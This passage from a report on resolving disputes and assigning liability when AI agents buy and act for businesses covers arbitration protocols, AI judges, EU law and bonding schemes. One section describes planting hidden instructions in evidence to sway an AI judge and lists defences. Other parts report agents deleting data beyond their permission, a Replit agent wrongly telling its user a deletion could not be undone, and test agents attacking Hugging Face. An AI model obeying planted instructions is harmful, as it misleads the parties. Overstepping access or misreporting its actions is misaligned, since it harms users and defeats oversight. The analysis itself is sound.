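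In Stone's hotel example, the panel split a $250 booking by returning $175 to the buyer and giving the hotel $75, although the buyer's vague request had caused the confusion. The same split in case B would give Ana $2,800 and Ben $1,200. If cloth and ink for 400 aprons cost Ben $2,500, he would lose $1,300 for printing what Ana's agent ordered. The panel has no power to charge the agent's provider. Ana would also forfeit $200 of her fee, because the example treats a 70% refund as a loss.

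A human panel might be hard to recruit. If three arbitrators share the $80, each earns about $27 for reading up to 20 files and ruling within a day. Forfeited fees may add to this, but Stone does not set an amount.

### Who may file a complaint

Under ADRP, only Ana or Ben can file a dispute. An agent that notices a problem can send its principal a short warning, which Stone calls a flag. The flag expires if the principal does nothing within 72 hours, or 14 days for larger sales. Ana can also file without a flag, or authorise someone in advance to file for her, such as a lawyer or a compliance team.

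This rule prevents a faulty agent from starting 1,000 disputes and spending its user's money on the fees. It also keeps the case between people who can pay and receive money. But it removes much of the benefit that agents could bring to small claims, since few people will review a flag over a $5 purchase. Flags also depend on agents reporting their own mistakes, as the one in the hotel example does, and a provider has little commercial reason to build an agent that creates evidence against the provider.

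Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, takes the opposite approach and lets agents file claims, answer them and submit evidence. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft specification from March 2026, also allows this if the agent stays within the authority its principal gave it. A spending limit for disputes would be a sensible compromise. For example, Ana could let her agent risk up to $20 a month on filing fees and approve anything larger herself.

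### Rulings that leave the record intact

Suppose Ben's log records a delivery on Friday and a panel finds that the aprons arrived on Monday. Under ADRP, the panel leaves the log unchanged and adds a signed ruling that contains the log's hash, the outcome and a hash of the panel's reasons. The escrow operator follows the latest valid ruling, so an appeal ruling, added in the same way, replaces the first one.

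Keeping both versions lets a later investigator see what Ben's system originally reported, and whether its reports are often wrong. Stone also wants arbitrators to look up earlier rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why they ruled differently. He has postponed the search tools they would need.

One dishonest arbitrator could override the rest of the panel unless the escrow operator runs further checks. A ruling against the log is supposed to need four votes out of five, but Stone's checking routine verifies a single arbitrator's signature and does not count votes. Since the latest ruling wins, the dishonest arbitrator would only need to sign last.

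### Who picks the arbitrators, and what if they are late?

Software would draw a panel at random from a list of approved arbitrators. This is an improvement on domain-name disputes, where the trademark owner chooses the dispute-resolution provider, but SwarmSync, the company behind the protocol, would still choose who is on the list. Stone acknowledges the risk that a single operator could control the list and leaves the solution to a later version.

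Stone's draft is inconsistent about what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. The table of deadlines and fees gives the buyer an automatic refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An earlier version from April, *ADRP* (2026), had the refund in both places, so Stone probably changed the text in September and forgot to update the table.

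The difference could decide case B. If the human panel took 25 hours, the table's rule would return $4,000 to Ana and leave Ben with 400 printed aprons. A buyer with a weak case could also try to stall, for instance by flooding the arbitrators with other disputes. Holding the money is the better rule, but it needs a time limit so that Ben does not wait indefinitely.

Stone restricts the first version to dealings between US businesses and leaves consumer and cross-border cases for later. A sale between Ana's café and Ben's shop would qualify, but the same order for a family party would not. The procedure would also be of little help in Case C, because a panel can only divide the money in escrow, and restoring the records cost $2,500.

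### The Agentic Dispute Protocol

Kotecha's protocol could handle a claim like case C, at least on paper, because its awards can include damages. The parties can choose arbitration, mediation or a ruling by a technical expert. In Kotecha's example, a panel of two AI judges and one human decides a $5,000 claim over a service that was slower than its contract allowed. The panel issues its decision as data for software and as a PDF for people.

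The protocol standardises messages and leaves the hard decisions to whichever company runs the dispute service. Kotecha sets no fees or deadlines and does not require anyone to hold money in advance. Notice of a claim goes to Ben's agent, and the service may rule against Ben if the agent fails to answer, so he could lose without ever hearing about the claim.

His text is also an Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and it expired on 17 April 2026. It bases binding decisions on a "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist. He presumably means the Federal Arbitration Act. Kotecha describes his company, Consulate, as the first to run the protocol in production, but he does not report how many cases it has handled. A sample entry for an AI arbitrator lists 15,420 completed cases, but it only illustrates the format.

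### Proving which terms applied

The Legal Context Protocol has stronger backing and a narrower purpose. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, launched it in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Circle are among its founding contributors, but they do not necessarily use it for their own sales.

Ben, the seller, publishes a small file at a fixed address on his website. Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch preview, the only required entry is a link to his terms. A hash of the terms and a dispute procedure are optional. As the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains, Ana's agent can retrieve the terms before it pays and record their hash with the payment. If Ben later changes his terms, both sides can prove which version applied.

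In case A, this would help whichever side the terms favour. If Ben's system wrote "delivery by Friday 12 June" into the terms for this sale, Ana could prove it. If his standard terms describe all delivery dates as estimates, Ben could prove that. It would not help resolve case B, because the protocol does not deal with an agent's mistakes or its authority, as the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* points out.

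The association says the protocol does not slow or block a deal, so the pause for human approval that PYMNTS reports would have to come from the agent's own software.

Agent Legal Context appears to be an earlier name for the same project, since both specifications use the same file name, companion paper and Integra software. The earlier specification went further on disputes by letting the seller choose a threshold, such as $1,000, below which fixed rules would decide automatically, provided the terms disclosed this. There had to be a way to bring larger disputes to a person. This arrangement is convenient for Ben but risky for Ana, because he could write the rules himself and set the threshold above the price of everything he sells.

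The Legal Context Protocol's preview makes dispute procedures optional and only advisory. The protocol's *Level 4* recommends them for complex, expensive deals. For small deals, where a dispute afterwards would cost too much, it suggests checking the delivery before payment. The protocol would therefore supply good evidence for a $400 order, but the parties would probably have no affordable place to use it.

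### Penalties agreed before the job starts

Tomašev and colleagues would put more of the remedy into the original contract. Agents would agree in advance how to verify the work and what automatic penalty applies if it fails. If a task is too vague to verify, the agent would break it into smaller parts until each part can be verified. For the aprons, this might mean approving a proof of the design before printing and checking the carrier's record afterwards.

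One proposed penalty would cover a loss that chargebacks and escrow leave out. If an agent fails to do a job and the buyer offers it to others, the first agent may have to pay any increase in price. Suppose Ben misses the Friday deadline and Ana's agent finds another printer who will do the job for $460. Ana would get her $400 back plus $60 from Ben.

The contract should also protect the seller by requiring compensation if the buyer cancels. That would help in case B if Ana notices the mistake an hour later. With a cancellation charge of 10%, she would pay Ben $400 and nobody would have to argue about the law of mistake.

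Automatic penalties work badly when the cause of a failure is disputed. A program can detect that the aprons were late but may have no record that Ana sent her logo two days after she promised it. Tomašev and colleagues would allow renegotiation after unforeseen events, and they mention outside auditors and panels for results that the buyer cannot verify. Those panels would face the same questions about selection and pay as Stone's.

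### Is it fair to consent once, at set-up?

Arbitration binds only people who have agreed to it. Under ADRP, Ana agrees when she sets up her agent, by signing what Stone calls an Arbitration Mandate. The mandate specifies the list of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens if a panel is late. She can replace it at any time, but the old one still governs deals already under way.

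The best reason to ask people to accept arbitration in advance is that they rarely agree to it after a dispute starts. Once Ben has the money, he gains nothing by agreeing. The EU's platform let traders decide after a complaint whether to use a dispute body, and very few agreed.

Ana's own signature is also better evidence of consent than an action by her agent. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* explains that contract law developed around people who browse, review and click, while agents spread these steps over time and across systems. This can make it unclear which terms the principal accepted, and when. Agent Legal Context's *Examples* treats an agent as consenting when it finds the terms and goes ahead, just as a person does by clicking "I agree" or using a website with a link to its terms. US courts are much less willing to enforce terms that were only linked, because the user may never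 have noticed them. That objection is weaker if an agent reads every document, but Ana still would not know she had given up her right to go to court.

For a US business, a signed mandate would have a good chance of being enforced in court. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce written arbitration agreements except for reasons that would defeat any contract, such as fraud or extreme unfairness. The Supreme Court has applied this rule even to consumers who had to accept a standard form. Stone is still right to forbid anyone from presenting ADRP as a guarantee that a court will order arbitration.

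One obstacle is that Ana and Ben each sign their own mandate. If hers specifies Delaware law and a refund when arbitrators are late, and his specifies Texas law and payment to the seller, it is unclear what they have agreed to, and Stone does not explain how to reconcile the two mandates. A court might also object to the fee, since $400 is far more than most US small-claims courts charge to hear a $4,000 case.

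Consumers in Europe have much more protection. Under the EU's 2013 directive on consumer disputes, an agreement made before a dispute does not bind a consumer if it takes away the right to go to court. In the UK, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer for claims of up to £5,000. Consent that a consumer gives when setting up an agent would therefore not be binding for most things the agent buys, although a seller could still bind itself in advance.

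Even if the signature is valid, Ana signs before she knows what her agent will buy or from whom, and her signature covers both a $5 report and a $4,000 order. If her provider makes the mandate a condition of using the agent, her only alternative is to find another agent.

She may also lose the chance to join other customers in a single case. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association, and law professor David Hoffman discuss class actions over errors that agents repeat in thousands or millions of transactions. They also see a growing role for arbitration, which would benefit McCormack's organisation. ADRP has no procedure for combining claims, so every buyer affected by the same faulty update would have to file separately and pay a fee.

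Consent at set-up is reasonable for two businesses if the fees are no higher than a court's and either side can still use a small-claims court. The American Arbitration Association's consumer rules already allow the use of small-claims court. For a large order, the agent should ask for consent again. Ana would have to approve a $4,000 purchase on a screen anyway, and one more line could show her who would decide a dispute and how much it would cost to start one.

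## Should an AI decide the dispute?

AI panels that rule on their own, like those in Stone's draft, are still only a proposal. In the closest service in use, run by the American Arbitration Association, an AI drafts the ruling and a human arbitrator signs it. The service opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, it now takes commercial cases too, so Ana and Ben could use it for their dispute over the aprons if both agreed.

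### How the AI Arbitrator works

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), case A would go like this:

1. Ana files her claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator. Ben has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses, she gets her money back.
2. Ana sends her evidence and arguments, Ben answers, and Ana can reply. Each step has a limit of ten business days.
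3. The AI summarises what each side submitted, and both sides can correct the summaries.
4. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award. Ana and Ben see neither the analysis nor the draft.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, though either side can object and get another. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typing or calculation errors.

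The association says the AI does not decide cases, but under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. How much this differs from a final decision depends on how carefully the arbitrator checks the AI's draft, and the parties can't tell because they never see the draft. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the preliminary decision. The association could at least publish how often its arbitrators change the winner.

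The AAA has published little about its AI arbitrator's results so far. It advertises rulings that come 20 to 25% faster and cost 35 to 45% less, but it had published nearly the same figures three weeks before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to early testing. By March 2026 the service had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to opt in. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it.

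Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association also projects that a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would cut the time by 40 to 50%, about twice the advertised saving. The parties would also have to finish early, because the deadlines above add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time for comments.

Other arbitration providers have been more cautious. JAMS offers AI transcription, and several institutions have issued guidance on how arbitrators may use AI. Courts have mostly used AI to help judges with repetitive claims. A local court in Frankfurt tested a program called Frauke on claims over delayed flights. It pulled the flight details from the file and offered the judge suitable passages from earlier rulings. Estonia's justice ministry later corrected 2019 press reports that the country was building a "robot judge" for small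 claims.

### How well do AI judges do?

Few experiments test whether an AI picks the same winner as a competent human. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) comes fairly close. Language models and legal experts scored the same 50 simulated mediations, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other at 0.34 on how satisfied the parties were, and the models agreed with the experts' majority view at 0.23 to 0.36. The experts agreed with each other at 0.61 on the risk of a lawsuit, and the models agreed with the majority view at about the same level. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the majority view of three experts is more consistent than the view of one.

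Some evidence also suggests that models can apply a rule sensibly. In five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that some models, like people, considered both a rule's wording and its purpose when judging whether someone had broken it. Models did much worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested them on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. They averaged 72% on factual correctness but less than 40% on legal reasoning. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably score much higher.

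An AI judge can also be inconsistent. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 hard questions, and they sometimes named a different winner when given the same text again. The questions came from cases that had divided the human judges, so models should be more consistent in a simple dispute, such as one over a late delivery.

Switching to a different model may change the verdict more often than rerunning the same one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used general tasks instead of disputes, a model repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, but different models agreed only 76% of the time. The models also tended to prefer whichever answer came first, and repeating the test did not average this out. The claimant in an arbitration usually files first, so this bias could favour Ana. In experiments, older models such as GPT-4 preferred longer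 answers and text they had written themselves. If newer models also prefer their own text, Ben could improve his chances by finding out which model the judge uses and having it write his defence.

An AI can judge consistently without judging accurately. The two models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) repeated their scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time but were not good substitutes for human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with each other far more than the human graders did, but their agreement reflected a pattern the models shared rather than human judgement. In the same experiment, the quality of a model's reasoning was almost no guide to whether it had predicted the court's decision. A wrong draft may therefore read as well as a right one, which could make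 errors harder for a reviewing arbitrator to catch.

AI judges also have different biases from people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed models less than it sways humans, but that models were more likely than humans to see a victim as morally good. This could help whichever side complains first and most vividly.

### Evidence written to fool the judge

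Suppose Ben hid a sentence in his product listing that made Ana's agent order 400 aprons. To prove this, Ana has to submit the listing as evidence, so the AI judge will read the sentence that fooled her agent. If the judge and the agent run on the same model, the sentence may well fool the judge too. Ben could also hide instructions in his own submission, for example in white letters on a white page, telling the judge to rule for him.

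A human arbitrator who reads the AI's draft might not notice, because the draft would give ordinary reasons. Letting the parties correct the summaries offers some protection, but Ana would lose much of it if she left the checking to her agent.

Even if everyone is honest, an AI judge that runs on the same model as an agent may repeat the agent's mistakes. The agent that bought the ticket with a 40-minute connection presumably treated 40 minutes as long enough, and a judge that runs on the same model is likely to do the same. The American Arbitration Association's system runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, and so do many people's agents. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three AI judges is wrong in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but still in 10% when they all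 make the same mistakes.

A dispute service can reduce these risks in several ways:

- It can remove hidden text and mark everything the parties submit as evidence, so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions.
- It can limit both sides to the same number of words, which reduces the advantage of a longer submission.
- It can run each case twice with the parties' submissions in the opposite order, and use models from different companies. If the results differ, a person should decide.
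- It can show each side what the other submitted, and rule against anyone who plants instructions.

None of these is a complete defence, since an attacker can write instructions that look like ordinary argument. Fixed fields would help, as they do in complaint forms. For most of case A, the judge would only have to fill in the promised date and the delivery date. Fields would not be enough in case B if the question is whether Ben should reasonably have suspected an error. Reasonableness is hard to reduce to fields because nobody fully knows what people consider when they judge it, or how they weigh those things, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out.

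### Does the law require a human?

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 does not specify whether an arbitrator must be human. In *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), law professor Amy Schmitz said that a US court might not enforce an award that no person had signed off on. The contrary argument is that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written, and the parties might have agreed to an AI arbitrator. French law on domestic arbitration and Dutch arbitration law both require the arbitrator to be a natural person.

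An award signed by a human arbitrator may still be open to challenge if the arbitrator relied on AI to decide the case. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer challenged an award partly because the arbitrator had allegedly used ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without reaching that question, because the dispute did not meet the $75,000 minimum for the court to hear it. A challenge over $400 would also fall below the minimum and would have to go to a state court. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because of over-reliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect this when the award contains no obvious errors.

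In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that federal law might override a complete ban on AI in arbitration. He also doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award, since US courts generally do not review an arbitrator's reasoning. Ana may therefore have no way to correct a bad ruling later, which makes it more important to check the draft before the arbitrator signs it. She can't claim compensation for a bad ruling either, because the association's rules exclude liability for both the association and the arbitrator.

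The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a court interpret facts or law or apply the law to a case, or if a dispute body outside the courts uses it in a similar way. Software that only sorts or translates documents is generally exempt, but software that drafts awards almost certainly is not. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs, design the systems for human oversight and protect them against manipulation. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so a dispute service needs to check which date applies.

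EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect an individual. A service can make them with the person's explicit consent, but it must let that person give their side, contest the result and have a human review it. Companies don't have these rights, though a sole trader might. A service can't easily avoid the rule by having someone sign the AI's decision without properly reviewing it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company makes an automated decision itself if lenders draw heavily on its score, and the same reasoning could apply to an AI-drafted decision that an arbitrator barely reads.

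### What each arrangement would cost

The best argument for AI decisions is that most people with a small claim will otherwise get no decision. In 2024 the association's flat rate for a human arbitrator in a fast-track commercial case was $1,350, or $1,450 in California and New York, according to IAALS, a legal research institute. Even without a filing fee, that is more than three times what Ana paid for the aprons. A small-claims court would charge her far less because taxpayers fund the judge, but it may be of little use if Ben is in another country.

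The AI Arbitrator does not solve this problem. If the award requires Ben to repay Ana's $2,500 fee, she gains $400 by winning and loses $2,500 by losing, so she needs about an 86% chance of winning to break even. If he doesn't have to repay it, she loses money even when she wins. The service makes more sense for case C, since an arbitrator can award damages. She would gain $2,500 by winning or lose $2,500 by losing, so she would need only an even chance of winning to break even.

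Most of the cost comes from having a person review every case. Instead, the AI could decide first, with a person involved only on appeal. Suppose the AI costs $1 per case, one case in ten goes to appeal, and an arbitrator spends half an hour on each appeal. At $300 an hour, the rate in an older version of the American Arbitration Association's *Costs of Arbitration*, each appeal costs $150, and the average cost across all cases is $16.

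| Who decides a $400 claim | Cost per claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A human arbitrator, on documents | $1,350 or more, plus a filing fee | Costs more than the claim |
| An AI drafts, an arbitrator signs | $2,500 | Costs more than the claim |
| An AI decides, an arbitrator hears appeals | About $16 on average | Errors stand if nobody appeals |
| An AI decides alone | About $1 | Nobody corrects errors |

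The $16 average excludes administrative costs and depends on how many people appeal. If half appealed, the average would be $76, which is still affordable for a $400 claim. With a refundable appeal fee of $150, Ana would need about a 27% chance of success to make an appeal worthwhile.

Sceptics object that arbitrators must also judge whether witnesses are credible, as Quinn Emanuel notes. This matters less when neither agent's principal saw what happened, because the main evidence is then the logs. A stronger objection is that one AI judge can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, whereas human arbitrators tend to make different ones. Appeals would catch only some of these mistakes, since people rarely appeal when only $20 is at stake.

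It is also unclear how independently people review an AI's work. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on judges who received AI advice about bail and sentencing, and finds that the advice had at most modest effects on their decisions. But that advice was often a risk score, which is easier to ignore than a finished ruling with reasons. An appeal arbitrator should therefore read the evidence and form a view before seeing what the AI decided.

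With those safeguards, an AI should decide small disputes that depend on documents, such as case A. A person should decide case B from the start if it depends on what Ben ought to have noticed, because $4,000 is enough to justify an hour or two of an arbitrator's time. For purchases too small to appeal, the service could have arbitrators check one ruling in a hundred at random. At $150 per check, that adds $1.50 to each case. If the arbitrators found a repeated error, the service could reopen every affected case, including those of people who never complained.

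## Who pays for losses larger than the price?

In case C, Ana could get her $400 back and still have to pay $2,500 to restore the customer records that Ben's agent deleted. To recover the $2,500, she needs someone who is legally responsible and has the money to pay.

A similar accident happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out Replit's coding agent. He said it deleted his production database, which held live data, although he had told it not to change any code without permission (AI Incident Database, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The agent told him that he could not roll the deletion back, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). Replit then separated test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

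Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble", according to NDTV. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the refund depended on Masad's goodwill. They also note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap most claims at twelve months' fees.

Lemkin was at least Replit's customer. Ana has no contract with Ben's provider, and her contract with Ben covers only aprons. Her one advantage is that she never agreed to the provider's liability cap.

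### Proving that someone was careless

Without a contract that covers the loss, Ana's usual claim is negligence. She has to show that Ben or his provider owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable business would have, and so caused her loss. If Ben's human assistant had carelessly deleted the records, Ben would generally have to pay even if he had done nothing wrong, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. An AI agent is not an employee, so Ana has to show that a person's careless decision led to the deletion. Ben might have ignored earlier warnings, or his provider might have released the agent without testing how it handles databases. If Ben used a well-reviewed agent with its normal settings, her claim against him could fail.

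Ana's own conduct can also reduce what she recovers. Suppose she kept no backup and gave the agent an account that could delete records, although it only had to check sizes. If a court put 40% of the blame on her, she would recover $1,500.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a rule that would make companies liable for how they design, deploy and supervise agents. It also considers a higher standard of care for agents built for a particular field than for general-purpose ones doing the same work. It acknowledges that this higher standard might lead large developers to avoid building specialised agents, even though these could be safer.

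People who were not part of the sale have a harder time recovering losses, because negligence law in many countries gives little protection against purely financial loss. Courts are cautious about these claims because one mistake can cost many people money. If the café closes for a day while Ana restores her records, her milk supplier loses a sale but usually cannot sue Ben. The same rule may apply to Ana's own claim, since courts differ on whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

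In Microsoft's simulated market, a rival invented an E. coli outbreak at a restaurant. The restaurant would have a better claim because defamation and false-advertising laws deal with such lies. If customers' agents had skipped the restaurant because of a software fault, it would probably have no claim.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an agent pays for the harm it causes, even without carelessness. Xu describes three ways to arrange this:

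- The person or company that created or runs the agent pays for everything.
- Every agent carries insurance, and the insurer then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.
- The agent's own locked-up cryptocurrency pays.

Xu would start with the first and gradually move towards the other two, because people who bear the whole risk will control their agents tightly and limit what the agents can do. But tight control is an advantage when an agent has access to a stranger's database.

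*Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes letting highly autonomous systems bear liability as separate legal entities, with compulsory insurance for high-risk uses. The insurance is essential because a company could otherwise give a risky agent only $500 in assets and leave its victims to share that amount.

As with mistaken purchases, the case for charging providers is stronger than the case for charging users like Ben, who cannot inspect the software.

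### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU holds manufacturers strictly liable, but only for certain losses. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent released earlier stays under the 1985 rules, unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product.

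The text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud. AI providers count as manufacturers. So does a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The victim still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier or prevent the provider from escaping liability:

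- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the victim shows that it is likely. The provider can still disprove it.
- The provider is liable for defects that arrive later through updates or machine learning, as long as it controls the software.
- An outsider's attack does not reduce the provider's liability if a defect contributed to the damage. This could matter when someone plants instructions for an agent.
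- No contract can limit the provider's liability to the victim.

None of this helps Ana recover the $2,500, because the directive does not cover business data. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed private data. If an agent deleted her family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she had a free backup. Even partly professional use rules out a claim for data, though not for other property, so the directive would cover a laptop that Ana uses both at home and at work but not a customer file used the same way. The legislators excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

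The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so a consumer whose agent sends money to a fraudster gets no compensation under it. ActuIA contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

Member states also have to pass laws to put the directive into effect, because a victim generally cannot use a directive directly against a private company. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

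A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have done more for Ana. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims outside contract. It would have introduced duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that the defendant could disprove, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Ana would still have had to show fault, but with a better chance of getting the provider's logs. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

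The European Parliament is now divided over bringing it back. In an October debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Act does not help Ana, because it regulates how companies build and use AI but does not give victims a right to compensation.

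Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so damage by an escaped test agent could fall outside the rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses who should answer for harm before an AI system goes on sale. The attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face made this question more urgent. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants liability to cover testing and development too.

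### A bond for damage to someone else's data

Even with a good legal claim, suing over $2,500 may cost more than it recovers. In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues published Recourse, a system that sets money aside before an agent acts. They designed it for agents that change other organisations' databases, code or cloud services, and it treats their actions in three ways:

- **Reversible:** software can reliably undo the action, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file. Nobody needs to pay.
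- **Compensable:** some harm may remain after the repair, but the parties can limit and measure it in advance. An example is deleting too many records when a backup exists.
- **Excluded:** nobody can credibly repair the harm or limit it in advance, as with data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical damage. The agent should need explicit approval for such actions.

Before an agent takes a compensable action, its operator registers a contract and locks up a bond. The contract specifies what the agent may do and to which data, how to repair a mistake, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. In the sample contract for a database, the maximum payout is $1,000 and the bond is $10,000, so that several claims can be open at once.

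After a failure, Recourse works like this:

1. Software signs a receipt that records what the agent changed.
2. A repair program tries to restore the data. A second signed receipt records what is still missing.
3. The contract's formula turns the two receipts into a sum.
4. The claim stands unless someone challenges it in time, as in UMA's system. Claims with weak evidence go to an arbitrator, such as Kleros.

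Repairing the damage first reduces the loss, and the remaining loss can be measured, for example by counting missing records, instead of relying on the victim's estimate. How strong a receipt is as evidence depends on who signed it. A receipt signed by the company that hosts Ana's database could trigger automatic payment. If only the operator's software signed it, an arbitrator has to decide, because the operator would be supplying the evidence against itself.

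### Case C under Recourse

In the original version of case C, Ben's agent only had permission to check sizes, so no contract would have covered deleting customer records. Recourse should have blocked the deletion, but if it went through anyway, the bond would pay nothing. This is a serious limit, because people most need protection against actions they never meant to allow.

Suppose instead that Ana had let the agent remove duplicate customer records, and it removed all 500. Typing them in again would cost $5 each, or $2,500 in total. The claim would then go through these tests:

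| Test | Question in case C | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did the contract allow deletions in the customer file? | No payout |
| Covered loss | Is the loss only missing records and lost working time? | No payout |
| No excluded harm | Did the records stay private? | No payout |
| Evidence | Did the database host sign the receipts? | Arbitration |
| Repair | Did the restore work before the deadline? | Arbitration |
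| Calculation | Does the formula give a sum? | Arbitration |
| Bond | Is enough money locked up? | Arbitration |

If the previous night's backup restores 480 records, the 20 still missing cost $100. If the contract also provides for $50 an hour for three hours without the system, Ana gets $250. If the backup is damaged, her loss is at least $2,500, but an arbitrator could award no more than the $1,000 maximum.

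### How much uncompensated harm remained

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a simulated database with deliberate faults. Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8%, plus or minus 12.6 percentage points, compared with permission checks and ordinary repair. Ordinary escrow by a trusted company reduced it equally well when it used the same payout rule.

In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, from 5,000 to 2,470. Payouts covered 1,198 of those units, less than half. The other 1,332 units of harm never happened because Recourse allowed fewer of the agent's damaging actions.

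The blockchain is therefore useful mainly when the two sides cannot agree on a company to hold the bond. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that network fees for an undisputed claim range from less than a cent to $278, depending on the network and its prices. The highest fees would exceed Ana's $250 payout. The researchers have also not yet tested Recourse with receipts from independent hosts, which automatic payment would usually require for a private database.

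### Why nobody checks small claims

Automatic payment is safe only if someone challenges false claims. Ben has a good reason to check Ana's claim if he posted the bond with his own money. If an insurer put up the money, he may not care, and the system would have to rely on outsiders, who would watch for false claims in order to earn the claimant's bond.

As with challenges in UMA's system, it pays to object only if the expected gain is above zero. With b for the claimant's bond, r × b for the challenger's bond, c for the cost of checking and p for the probability that the claim is false, this means:

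p × b − (1 − p) × r × b − c > 0

Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p × b × (1 + r) > r × b + c. Dividing by b × (1 + r) gives the threshold:

p > (r + c/b) ÷ (1 + r)

Suppose checking costs $5, both bonds are equal (r = 1), and each is 10% of the claim:

| Claim | Each bond | How sure a challenger must be |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $250 | More than 51% |
| $250 | $25 | More than 60% |
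| $50 | $5 | More than 100% |
| $20 | $2 | More than 175% |

No outsider who wants to make money will challenge the two smallest claims, because they would have to be more than 100% sure of winning. Reducing the challenger's bond does not help, because when checking costs as much as the claimant's bond (c/b = 1), the threshold is 100% whatever the value of r.

In practice the problem is worse, because a watcher has to spend the $5 before knowing whether a claim is false. If 2% of claims are false, finding one takes 50 checks on average, which cost $250. Even catching a false $2,500 claim would only just cover that cost. In the researchers' simulation, losses were about five times as high when nobody challenged inflated claims. Larger bonds would attract more watchers, but they would also deter honest claimants, few of whom would risk $250 to claim $20.

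### Insurance for agents

A bond ties up money that a business rarely needs, whereas insurance lets many businesses share one pool of money. If one business in 1,000 suffers a $2,500 loss each year, each business pays an average of $2.50 a year to cover it, plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit.

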